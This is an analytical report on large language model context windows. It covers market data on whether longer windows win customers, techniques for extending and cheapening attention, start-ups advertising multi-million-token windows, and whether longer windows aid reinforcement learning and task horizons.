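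OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Many are start-ups and app makers, and large companies often buy directly from a developer or a cloud provider. Aubakirova and colleagues had no access to the prompts. An automatic classifier sorted about 0.25% of them into categories, using at most the first 1,000 characters of each. In a long prompt, those characters may contain only the standing instructions.

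Their spending data are a better test of whether length wins customers. From May 2025, when the category data begin, Anthropic received over 60% of programming spending for most of the period, while Google's share was about 15%. Until August, Anthropic's models accepted only 200,000 tokens, a fifth of Google's limit. OpenAI had sold a million-token window since April, but its share was only about 2% in July. That share then rose to about 8%, in months when OpenAI's flagship had a 400,000-token window.

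The shares leave out xAI, which gave its coding model away for part of the period, and they are measured in dollars, which favors Anthropic because its prices are higher. Even so, Anthropic had the shortest window of the three companies and was far ahead in the work that uses the longest inputs. Its share fell below 60% for the first time that November, three months after it started selling a million-token window.

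### What buyers pay for length

Comparing developers can't isolate the effect of context length, because their models differ in many other ways. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating it with two statistical analyses. The paper uses prices and usage from OpenRouter, and scores from Artificial Analysis that combine eight tests of ability.

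The economists first compared the list prices of 152 models with similar scores. Models with longer windows cost less, though they should cost more if buyers valued length and sellers could charge for it. Each doubling of the window went with an input price 16% to 21% lower, depending on which other differences the economists adjusted for. The relationship held among models of similar age from the same developer.

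The analysis suggests that developers have not been able to charge more for a model simply because its window is longer. It does not show that buyers dislike long windows. Designs that shrink the KV cache would produce the same pattern, because they make models both cheaper to run and better able to accept long inputs. Google has also given its cheap, fast models million-token windows for years. The analysis uses a single input price for each model, so it probably misses surcharges on long requests.

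In the other analysis, Demirer and colleagues held quality fixed by comparing companies that run the same open-weight model. These hosts set their own prices and sometimes cut the window to save memory, although about 44% of them offer the same length for a given model. The preferred estimate, from 32,539 daily observations, amounts to:

daily tokens ∝ price^−1.11 × window length^0.22

A host that doubles its context window would gain about 16% more usage, as much as it would gain from cutting its price by 13%. But the estimate for window length is much less precise than the one for price, with a 95% interval that runs from a 16% loss of usage to a 61% gain.

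Simpler comparisons produced larger estimates. When the economists adjusted only for the date and for the hosts' prices and speeds, doubling the window was associated with 77% more usage. When they compared hosts of the same model, the figure fell to 21%, so most of the apparent effect of window length came from differences between models. Their preferred estimate is based on how usage changes when a host changes its own window, but hosts do this too rarely to give a clear answer.

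Some of the remaining effect may also come from how requests are routed rather than from what customers prefer. A host with a short window can't receive a request that doesn't fit, even if the customer would have been happy with a shorter request. And when the customer doesn't choose a host, OpenRouter's software often does, based partly on price.

The study has no similar estimate for the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, because other companies that sell them usually charge the same price. So the best available estimate of what a longer context window is worth leaves out the market's largest sellers.

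### Who switched when new models came out

Demirer and colleagues also tracked usage for 20 days before and after major launches. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose. Use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell little. Both Claude models had windows of 200,000 tokens, so customers switched for reasons other than window length. Usage later shifted from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way.

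Google's launches looked different. Gemini 2.0 Flash had a million-token window and quickly became popular, but no rival visibly lost usage. The model's customers seem to have brought new work to OpenRouter. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained share gradually while use of Claude 3.7 and a DeepSeek model stopped growing, but the economists saw no sudden change that would indicate switching.

None of these launches isolates the effect of window length from the effects of quality, speed and price. The best opportunity to isolate it came on August 12, 2025, when Anthropic extended the window of Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million without releasing a new model. Demirer and colleagues didn't study that date, but it falls within the 40 days they plotted around the launch of xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 in late August. They report that use of Sonnet 4 stayed on a steady trend around the Grok launch, and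 they mention no jump earlier in the period.

A fivefold longer window therefore doesn't seem to have brought a sudden rise in usage. This is weak evidence about whether longer windows win customers, because the longer window was still in beta and carried a surcharge. A company that wants to use it may also need months to rebuild its software, and a change among the few customers with very long inputs might not show up in total tokens.

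Customers could use one developer's model for most work and another's for long documents. Data from Microsoft's cloud service, which Demirer and colleagues used alongside OpenRouter's, suggest that few do. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025, but most of these firms still sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones on Microsoft's service, so the figures are weak evidence about switching between rival developers. Still, a developer whose only advantage is a longer window may struggle to win even a customer's long requests if the customer prefers another model for everything else.

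### An advantage in coding, or a standard feature?

The best argument that length was a real advantage is that customers may have been waiting for a long window that worked. A million-token window was of little use in 2024, when Gemini 1.5 Pro became inaccurate on far shorter inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use far longer inputs, and Demirer and colleagues report that Google's share of OpenRouter's tokens had risen to just above 40% by the middle of 2025.

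If long windows drove Google's gain, it should have been largest in programming, where inputs are longest. But Google's share of programming spending stayed at about 15% from July to November. Spending understates Google's usage because its tokens are cheap. Even so, lower prices and better models explain Google's overall rise at least as well as its window does, and that rise came when Google offered half the window it had a year earlier.

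A longer window could still have mattered to some coding customers, such as the makers of Devin Review, whose largest jobs didn't fit in 200,000 tokens. The usage data are too coarse to show how many such customers there were, but they do show that most programmers who paid for models in mid-2025 either found 200,000 tokens sufficient or valued other qualities more.

Rapid turnover also makes it hard for any single feature to hold customers. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had about 60% of its traffic, and none existed in February. In the 2026 journal version of the study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis again found that the leading models changed often and that none dominated every kind of work. A customer who chose Gemini for its window in 2024 could have reconsidered several times before OpenAI or Anthropic matched it.

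The three leading developers now all offer windows of about a million tokens, mostly without a surcharge, so length gives customers little reason to choose one over another. A developer with a shorter window could still lose sales. OpenAI's flagship had a 400,000-token window in December 2025 and a million-token one three months later, by which time Google's models and Anthropic's newest Opus already offered a million. OpenAI may have just finished the work then, but it also had reason to match its rivals so that large customers wouldn't switch to them for a longer window.

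## How easily can rivals copy a longer window, and which developers does it favour?

Rivals can often match a developer's advertised window length within a year. Most methods for lengthening windows are in public papers, often with working code, and engineers can add several of them to an existing model. Training a model to use the longer window well is harder and depends more on money and data.

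### Accepting longer inputs

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a model needs another way to represent where each token is. Most models rotate the numbers in each query and key by angles that grow with the token's position, some quickly and some slowly. The attention score for two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. If a model has trained on 8,000 tokens at a time, its slowest rotations have covered only part of a circle. At 100,000 tokens, they reach angles that did not occur in training, and the model's answers break down.

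Rescaling slows the rotations:

angle = position × rotation speed ÷ stretch factor

With a stretch factor of 16, position 128,000 gets the angles that position 8,000 had before. But the angles of neighboring tokens also move closer together, which makes word order harder to recover. YaRN, a method from August 2023, largely avoids this by stretching only the slow rotations and leaving unchanged the fast ones, which the model uses to tell neighboring tokens apart.

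The model then needs training on long documents. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), from Subquadratic, a start-up that specializes in long inputs, describes raising the length in four stages from 262,000 tokens to 2 million. The company then trained the model on about a trillion tokens of books, documents and code, which it says improved retrieval more than anything else it tried. By comparison, the original training of DeepSeek V4 Pro used 33 trillion tokens, according to *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) from the start-up Magic. Extending a model is expensive for a small company, but far cheaper than building one from scratch.

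FlashAttention, which Stanford researchers published in 2022, makes training with long windows practical by reducing memory traffic. A simple implementation of attention writes every attention score to the chip's main memory and reads it back. FlashAttention computes the scores in small blocks in the processor's own fast memory and keeps only running totals, so the chip never has to store all the scores at once. The result is exact, and the number of multiplications hardly changes.

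Ring attention, from October 2023, splits one input across many chips. Each chip holds the queries for its own section of the text and passes keys and values to the next chip while it computes, until every section has attended to all the earlier ones. Doubling the number of chips doubles the length that fits, but the total work still grows quadratically with length. Mnemosyne, a serving system from 2024, also splits single requests across chips. It targets inputs of 10 million tokens without approximating attention, according to PromptLayer's *Unlocking Infinite Stories* (2024).

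### Making long inputs cheaper

Other methods reduce what the chips store or compute. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values. In latent attention, the chips store a compressed version of the keys and values. *Exact Linear Attention* (2026) points out that sharing only divides the size of the cache by a constant. The same is true of compression, so with either method a window ten times as long still needs a cache ten times as large.

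Sparse attention reduces how much of the cache each token uses. DeepSeek's version, which *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes, has two steps. A small component called the lightning indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, using short queries and keys and few heads. Full attention then applies only to the tokens with the highest scores, 2,048 of them in DeepSeek-V3.2. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) gives the cost of each step:

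indexer cost ∝ length² × size of the short keys × indexer heads

attention cost ∝ length × tokens selected × size of the full keys

At a million tokens, each query applies full attention only to the 2,048 earlier tokens that the indexer selects, or about one five-hundredth of the text. But the indexer still scores every pair of tokens, so it delays quadratic growth in computation without eliminating it. The chips must also keep the whole cache, because the next query might select any token.

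Linear attention avoids the growing cache. As *Every Attention Matters* (2025) explains, the model keeps a square table of numbers for each attention head and updates it with every new token. The table stays the same size however long the input is, and computation grows only in proportion to the input's length. But a million tokens have to fit in the same space as a thousand. *KVBuffer* (2026) notes that basic linear attention is worse than ordinary attention at retrieving details from long inputs.

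Developers therefore combine linear and full attention. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has three linear layers for every layer of full attention. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that its designers found this ratio best. Only a quarter of the layers keep a cache that grows with the context, so the cache is about 75% smaller than it would be with full attention in every layer. *Exact Linear Attention* reports that, at a million tokens of context, Kimi Linear generates a token in 1.84 milliseconds, compared with 11.48 milliseconds for a model with latent attention in every layer.

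It is less clear how much accuracy this mixture loses on very long inputs. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) found that models with three to six linear layers per full-attention layer could match the recall of full attention, but its largest model had 1.3 billion parameters and its inputs were only 4,096 tokens long. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) describes a more radical mixture, in which the remaining attention layers attend only to the most recent tokens. Memory use then stops growing, but only the fixed-size tables hold information from older tokens.

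### How quickly methods spread

The table shows when each method appeared and one early user other than its inventors.

| Method | Published | Early use by another developer | Delay |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Grouped-query attention | Google, May 2023 | Meta's Llama 2, July 2023 | 2 months |
| YaRN | Independent researchers, August 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 9 months |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek, May 2024 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, July 2025 | 14 months |
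| Gated DeltaNet (linear attention) | NVIDIA and MIT, December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, September 2025 | 9 months |
| Lightning indexer | DeepSeek, September 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 | 5 months |
| Memory Sparse Attention | EverMind AI, March 2026 | 0G Labs' 0GM-2.0, December 2026 | 9 months |

Several of these methods have spread widely. *HySparse* (2026) lists mixed designs from MiniMax, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Google and Xiaomi, though some combine full attention with short windows instead of linear layers. DeepSeek's indexer has led to variants such as *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026), which appeared eleven months after the original.

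The delays probably overstate how long a lead lasts, because each includes the wait for a rival's next model. The table also covers only developers that publish their designs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can read the same papers, but outsiders wouldn't see how soon they used them.

Developers can avoid some of the wait by converting an existing model. DeepSeek added its indexer to DeepSeek-V3.1 through further training and changed nothing else in the design. Subquadratic started SubQ 1.1 Small from another developer's open-weight model and replaced its attention mechanism. The start-up Manifest AI did the same with an open coding model of 3 billion parameters, according to TWIML AI's *Recurrence and Attention for Long-Context Transformers with Jacob Buckman* (2025).

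Google did not publish the full design behind its million-token window, but this didn't protect its lead for long. Willison (2024) recorded Google's preview of the window in February 2024, along with a research result at 10 million tokens. Nine months later, Alibaba was selling Qwen2.5-Turbo with a million-token window, about five months before OpenAI reached that length. According to Willison, sparse attention had cut the time Qwen2.5-Turbo took to read a full window from 4.9 minutes to 68 seconds.

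Alibaba had matched the length but not the quality. Qwen2.5-Turbo scored 100% at finding a hidden password in a million tokens, but Epoch AI estimated Qwen Turbo's usable length at only 57 tokens. In April 2026, AI Central's *The million token models* called the million-token window a commodity, while scores on MRCR, the test with several similar passages, still ranged from 26.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 78.3% for Opus 4.6. For at least two years after Google's preview, rivals could copy the window's length much more easily than the ability to use it well.

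### Memory, chips and data

If everyone has the same methods, the advantage goes to developers with more of the resources those methods require, of which memory is the scarcest. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026) cites an estimate by the market researcher IDC that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of available memory capacity. A large developer can sign such agreements years ahead, while a start-up usually has to rent chips at the current price. Subquadratic uses smaller cloud companies because its chief executive found the largest ones "very expensive", according to an article from The New Stack reposted on SoylentNews.

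Scarcity also favours designs that need less memory. If Kimi K2.6 kept a growing cache in only a quarter of its layers, a million tokens would take about 9 GB of memory instead of 35 GB. A GB200 rack could then hold nearly 1,500 users with million-token contexts at once, instead of 370. A small company with that design could serve as many long requests as a company using the older design on four times as many racks. But the larger company can adopt the design too, and it would still have more racks.

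A developer's size gives it less of a cost advantage in serving long requests than short ones, because a larger batch spreads the cost of reading the model's weights over more users but doesn't reduce the cost of reading each user's cache. Once cache reads make up most of the memory traffic, a start-up with a few dozen heavy users pays roughly as much per user as a large developer would, if both pay the same for chips.

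Training data probably favor the large developers more. Anyone can get books and code, but records of agents working for hours, including their mistakes and corrections, come mostly from running agents. A company with a popular coding agent can collect these records where its customers allow it, and can afford to generate more by having its own models practice long tasks. That would help explain why closed models did so much better on LOCA-bench's larger office tasks than open-weight models, even those with windows at least as long.

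### Open-weight developers

Chinese developers, who publish many of the leading open-weight models, have had a particular reason to shrink the cache because US export controls have limited their supply of advanced chips. Latent attention, the lightning indexer and Kimi Linear all came from Chinese companies. When DeepSeek introduced the indexer in September 2025, it cut its prices by more than half.

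They have mostly used the savings to lower costs, not to set records for window length. Kimi K2.6 and the four Chinese models in LOCA-bench all have windows of 260,000 tokens or less. MiniMax was an exception. Linear attention let its MiniMax-01, released in January 2025, accept up to 4 million tokens, a length that *Exact Linear Attention* calls prohibitively expensive with full attention. The company then returned to full attention for its M2 series because it considered that design better, and MiniMax-M2.1 has a window of 200,000 tokens, 95% shorter than the length advertised for MiniMax-01.

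Developers also find it harder to profit from a longer window when they make the model's weights public. Any cloud company can then run the model and offer the same window, so much of the revenue may go to others. Customers benefit most, along with new companies that need a model to build on, as Subquadratic did.

### Start-ups that advertise the longest windows

Several young companies have advertised far longer windows than the leading developers sell.

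| Company | Funding | Longest advertised length (tokens) | What customers could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magic | $515 million by August 2024 | 100 million (August 2024) | Nothing released by September 2026 |
| Subquadratic | $29 million seed round | 12 million (May 2026) | 4 million from December 2026 |
| Refiant AI | $5 million seed round | 10 million (July 2026) | 10 million, free of charge |
| Mirendil | $1 billion in November 2026 | 10 million (October 2026) | Applications for early access in October 2026 |

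Refiant AI had the least money of the companies but was the first to offer a 10-million-token window to everyone, so advertising a very long window evidently takes little capital. TechCabal's *Refiant AI launches 10 million-token large language model* (2026) reports no test of how well the model uses that window.

Magic made the largest claim in *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), which introduced LTM-2-mini, a model that could take in 100 million tokens, or about 10 million lines of code. Magic calculated that Llama 3.1 405B would need 638 H100 chips to store one user's cache at that length, and that its own design needed a small fraction of one.

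Magic's test was better than most. Magic argued that the usual test, which hides a sentence in a long text, is too easy because the sentence looks out of place, so a model can recognize it and ignore the rest. Magic instead filled the window with pairs of random strings and asked the model to follow a chain from one string to the next. Recall was perfect up to 32 million tokens and between 85% and 95% at 100 million. However, Magic had trained the model on such strings. Its separate coding prototype was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models, and Magic admitted that the prototype wasn't good enough at programming.

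Two years later, Magic still had no product. It said in its September 2026 update that early attempts to train larger models "kept blowing up", so it turned to making basic training more stable and efficient. By its own measurements, it now matches DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation. On a private set of competition mathematics problems, its newest model scored 72% after a short period of reinforcement learning, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra, 75% for Kimi K3 and 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Magic's score is impressive for a training run that cost about $4 million, but the improvement came from dozens of changes to training, not from the long window. Magic's history suggests that a very long window is of little use until the model is good.

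Mirendil took a similar route more quickly. Mirendil (2026) says that one researcher working with AI agents trained its base model in three and a half months, for less than $10 million in computing. The company then developed it into Fern, whose 10-million-token window holds nearly 500,000 lines of code or several days of an agent's records. Fern 0.1 was not yet open to the public in late October, according to *Mirendil 推出首款大模型 Fern 0.1，支持千万级上下文专注智能体开发* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews. With its full window in use, Fern correctly answered 45% of multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts.

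Some companies advertise an even larger "memory" that isn't a window in the usual sense. Riley (2026), in *0G Labs unveils 0GM-2.0 AI model with 120 times the memory*, reports that 0GM-2.0 can draw on 120 million tokens by looking up earlier material in a built-in store. 0G Labs took the method from EverMind AI's paper and enlarged the model from 4 billion to 35 billion parameters. The model's score on the hardest of ten memory tests rose from 2.69 to 4.48 out of 5, though a larger model would probably have scored higher with any method.

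### From 12 million tokens to 4 million

Subquadratic's model is the best test of whether a longer context window can win customers, because it is on sale with published prices and scores. Its method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention, also selects a few earlier tokens for each new one, but the company says the computation needed to select them grows only in proportion to the input's length, unlike that of DeepSeek's indexer.

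*Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) describes Subquadratic's record 12-million-token window as a research result. The product was named SubQ 1M-Preview, but SiliconANGLE's headline used the longer figure (*Subquadratic launches with $29M to bring 12M-token context windows to AI*, 2026). On the MRCR test, the research version scored 83 and the product scored 65.9, below GPT-5.5's 74. Dangel, then the company's chief executive, compared these scores with Opus 4.7's 32.2. Opus 4.6, which he used for comparisons on other tests, had scored more than twice as high as Opus 4.7 on MRCR.

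The next version, SubQ 1.1 Small, found a hidden sentence 98% of the time at 12 million tokens, though it was trained mostly at 1 million. Magic's criticism of such tests applies here, since a model that can pick out one odd sentence may still fail to relate thousands of ordinary sentences to one another.

Savant, the version that went on general sale on December 2, 2026, accepts 4 million tokens. Dotson (2026), in *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model to bring low-cost, ultra-long-context reasoning to agents*, asked why the limit wasn't 12 million. Alex Whedon, now the chief executive, said he wanted customers to get used to 4 million first. The businesses he works with usually limit themselves to between 100,000 and 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. If Subquadratic has to persuade customers to use longer windows, unmet demand for them is probably small for now.

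The speed figures support the claim of nearly linear growth. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports that the first token of the answer arrives after 10.3 seconds with a million tokens of input and after 45 seconds with 4 million, or 4.4 times as long. If quadratic attention accounted for most of the work, the wait would be close to 16 times as long. The company also advertises 575 times less attention computation than a dense model needs at 4 million tokens, but this is weak evidence of its lead over rivals that already use sparse or linear attention.

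### Savant and the large developers' cheaper models

The scores and prices in the table come from Subquadratic's announcement and its product page, *Efficiency is Intelligence*. The average price is weighted as seven parts cached input, two parts new input and one part output.

| | Savant | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 | Gemini Hydrogen | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Window (tokens) | 4 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
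| Reasoning across documents (AA-LCR) | 84.5 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 72.3 | 84.2 |
| Programming (DeepSWE) | 66.4 | 71.0 | 59.9 | – | 66.6 |
| Financial tasks (Fin-RATE) | 52.2 | 64.8 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 46.4 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 92.4 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 96.8 | 90.5 |
| New input, per million tokens | $0.10 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.20 |
| Cached input, per million tokens | $0.01 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.075 | $0.02 |
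| Average price, per million tokens | $0.08 | $1.47 | $0.39 | $1.10 | $0.13 |

Savant is a capable small model. Its DeepSWE score is unlikely to come from memorized answers, because Epoch AI says the test consists of newly written programming tasks that agents must complete without internet access. But none of the rivals in the table is its developer's best model, and Sonnet 5.5 beats Savant on three of the four tests. GPT-6 Luna is within two points of Savant on three of the tests and costs about five cents more per million tokens on average.

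Savant's price advantage over Haiku 5.5 is also uncertain. Subquadratic lists Haiku's input price as 50 cents, but Anthropic's overview lists it as starting at 10 cents, the same as Savant's. A start-up may also sell below cost to attract its first customers, so Savant's prices don't prove that its design is cheaper to run.

If Subquadratic can sustain these prices, one argument for substitutes such as compaction becomes weaker. An agent could reread a full 4-million-token window for four cents a step, only twice the cost of rereading a 100,000-token summary with Fable 5.2. Whether Subquadratic's weaker model with the complete record is better than Fable 5.2 with a summary depends on the task.

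General ability has been rising too fast for a longer context window to make up for falling behind. In May 2026 Dangel reported a score of 81.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, one point above Opus 4.6. By September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, at 96.4%. The test setups may differ, but probably not by enough to explain a 15-point gap. A start-up that builds on an open-weight model can catch up by moving its attention method to a newer model, but it must repeat the long-document training.

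Savant has been on sale for only three days, so there are no usage data yet. The two customers Subquadratic quotes on its product page don't mention the window. One chose Savant for speed and cost, and the other says the model matched leading models on financial filings at about a twentieth of the price. If customers began to leave for longer windows, the large developers could respond with published methods, and Google has had a 10-million-token research result since February 2024.

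## Do longer windows speed up the making of more capable models?

Rivals can match a longer window within a year or so, but its developer could still benefit if the window helped train a better model. Epoch AI expects this to happen mainly through reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat successful attempts. A longer window lets the model attempt longer tasks, check longer pieces of work and build more complex tasks for other models to practice on. Agents that can handle more material may also take over more AI research.

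### Longer rollouts

Researchers call one complete attempt at a task a rollout. It includes the instructions, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Suppose a model has to fix a bug in a large program, and reading the code and running tests takes 300,000 tokens. If the context window holds only 200,000, the rollout ends before the model has fixed the bug, and the attempt scores zero.

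A task on which every rollout scores zero teaches the model nothing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used a typical method in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The model tries each problem 16 times, and each rollout gets credit for how far it beats the average:

advantage of a rollout = its reward − average reward of all 16 rollouts

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model's weights. A longer limit helps if it allows a few of them to succeed, and running more rollouts also helps. A model that succeeds once in 100 tries has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 rollouts and a 95% chance in 300. Epoch AI gives choosing research directions as an example of a task with such rare rewards, where it can take months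 to find out whether a choice was good.

The rollouts in published experiments have been much shorter than the context windows that developers sell. Khatri and colleagues, who did most of their work at Meta, usually allowed 12,288 tokens for reasoning, plus 2,048 each for the problem and the solution. They chose that limit to get results faster, then confirmed that their method still improved predictably with 32,768 tokens of reasoning.

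*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes raising a model's output limit from 40,000 tokens to 80,000 in five steps. The quality of the model's writing fell late in training at each length. Failed rollouts had lengthened faster than successful ones and reached the limit first, so the last part of the window held mostly text that training was steering the model away from. Longer rollouts can therefore make training unstable as well as expensive.

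Google and OpenAI were already selling models with million-token windows when these two papers appeared, so the maximum window length was not what kept the rollouts short. The leading developers don't publish the rollout lengths they use in training, but models that work on software for hours have probably trained on much longer rollouts than those in the papers.

### Training past the end of the window

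According to *FoldAct* (2025), a fixed context length limits the difficulty of the tasks a model can learn to solve. Compaction relaxes this limit. In *CompactionRL*, a single rollout can span several windows, and every segment used in training receives the reward for the finished task.

Models can also apply what they learn on shorter tasks to longer ones. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025) tested an agent that works on parts of a task in separate branches. It had trained on tasks that needed at most 10 branches, but used an average of 32.6 when the researchers combined 50 questions into one task. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the agent's score stopped rising beyond 320,000 tokens because it had already completed most of the tasks.

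Compaction can also fail during training. *T1* (2026) reports a training run in which the requested summaries were too long for the space available, and 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated work they had already done. The average rollout grew from 22 turns to 30, and more rollouts ran out of time. The run still produced rewards, so the fault was easy to miss. Penalizing long rollouts would not have fixed it, because the agents would still have lacked the rest of their history.

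Even when compression works, agents perform worse than they do with their full history. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) compared agents that kept their full history with agents that compressed it at various lengths. Agents with tighter window limits succeeded less often and took more steps. As the limits tightened, their chance of succeeding on all three tries fell faster than their chance of succeeding at least once. This inconsistency is a serious problem in a product, but probably a smaller one in training, where occasional successes are enough to learn from.

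Developers avoid some of these losses with a longer window. It is unknown how much faster a model improves as a result, because none of these papers compares the same model trained with windows of different lengths, such as 200,000 and a million tokens.

### Checking long work

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score each rollout. When one model scores a 150,000-token report written by another, it must read the report and any sources, then reason about whether the conclusions follow. With a 200,000-token window, only 50,000 tokens remain for the sources and the reasoning. Epoch AI argues that this kind of checking has already been crucial to progress, citing the "Universal Verifier" that OpenAI used to improve GPT-5.

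Some long outputs can be checked without a reader. For example, a program can test a software repair no matter how many files the repair changed. For tasks that do need a reader, poor judgment may be a bigger obstacle than a short window. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Few philosophical arguments come close to filling a million-token window, so window length probably doesn't explain the result.

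### Building places to practice

An environment is the setting a model practices in, including the tools, data, tasks and a way to score them. To train Kimi K2, Moonshot AI combined existing tool servers with tools that language models invented, then had models generate agents, tasks and records of the agents at work. Epoch AI expects better environments to require long reasoning or long agent runs. An agent might build a copy of a company's accounting system, fill it with a year of invoices, plant an error and write a program that recognizes the right correction. A long window would help it keep the invoices, accounts and scoring program consistent.

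Agents are still bad at creating environments for training and evaluation. At OpenAI they succeeded in 29% of such tasks, compared with 72% for answering technical questions, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, which are similar to environments because they combine tasks with a way to score them. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI's flagship model already has a million-token window, so a short window is unlikely to be the main reason its agents fail.

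### Do longer tasks require longer windows?

If context windows limited what models could do, models should have completed longer tasks as windows grew. The best-known measure of task length is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR runs each model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works on them, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

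After METR published its first paper on the measure in 2025, commenters on an online forum disagreed about what it implied for context. One considered long tasks the best available evidence of how well models use long contexts. The commenter conceded that other abilities also affect performance on these tasks, but argued that if context was a bottleneck at all, a model that used it badly could not do well. Since performance was improving quickly, the commenter reasoned, models were probably getting better at using context too.

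Another replied that many long tasks are lists of steps in which each step needs only the previous step's output. Models get better at these by making fewer serious mistakes. They still struggled with tasks that require remembering and learning from everything they have done. When Claude played Pokémon, for example, it got stuck in loops and had to relearn the same things dozens of times. A commenter also suspected that METR's tasks favor agents without long-term memory. One of its hour-long tasks was to write a decoder from a few example files that could easily fit in the window, but an hour-long repair to a large software project may depend on far more code.

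The arithmetic of the cups task supports the point about reliability. If any mistake ruins a task, a model that gets 99% of steps right will complete a 69-step task about half the time. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% would let it complete a task ten times as long, 693 steps, equally often, with no improvement in memory.

Reliability is partly linked to context length, however. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models could carry out many more steps in a single turn if they reasoned first, even though the reasoning used up part of the window. A model with a longer window has more room for this reasoning, which can make it more reliable.

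METR's description of its tasks gives both sides some support. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, or a search through ten million words as a long one, because many people or models could split the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs to remember its earlier work to do this. But METR also makes its tasks self-contained, so that a new hire or freelancer could start on them without knowing the project. The tasks therefore leave out much of the background that would fill a long window in a real job.

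### Task lengths grew while windows stood still

The table sets METR's estimates beside the windows that developers sold.

| Model | Released | Advertised length (tokens) | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | up to 32,000 | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 200,000 | 4 minutes |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 128,000 | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 200,000 | 1 hour 41 minutes |
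| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1,000,000 | 3 hours 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 200,000 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 400,000 | 6 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1,000,000 | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 1,050,000 | 5 hours 42 minutes |

Context windows and task horizons grew at different times. The window became at least six times as long from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, while the horizon didn't change. The horizon then became 80 times as long from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, with the window still at 200,000 tokens.

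The lack of growth in the first period is especially good evidence that longer windows did not help much with METR's tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. In that range, even a small gain in ability should lengthen the horizon considerably. If longer windows had helped much, the horizon should have risen well above four minutes by early 2024.

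The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 looks like better evidence that long windows help, since the window became five times as long and the horizon more than doubled. But Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The true change could therefore be anything from nothing to more than tenfold. GPT-5.4 had a window more than twice as long as GPT-5.2's, but its estimated horizon was slightly shorter. Estimates of long horizons also rest on few measurements. METR (2026) had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had timed people on only five of them, and it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

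These dates show that task lengths can grow very quickly without longer advertised windows, but not that context is unimportant. The rapid rise in usable length shows that models learned to use far more of the same window. Agents can also use compaction to continue past the end of a window, and METR runs some of its tests in Claude Code and Codex, which both offer it. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar interactive games, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6's score just by keeping the model's earlier reasoning and turning on compaction.

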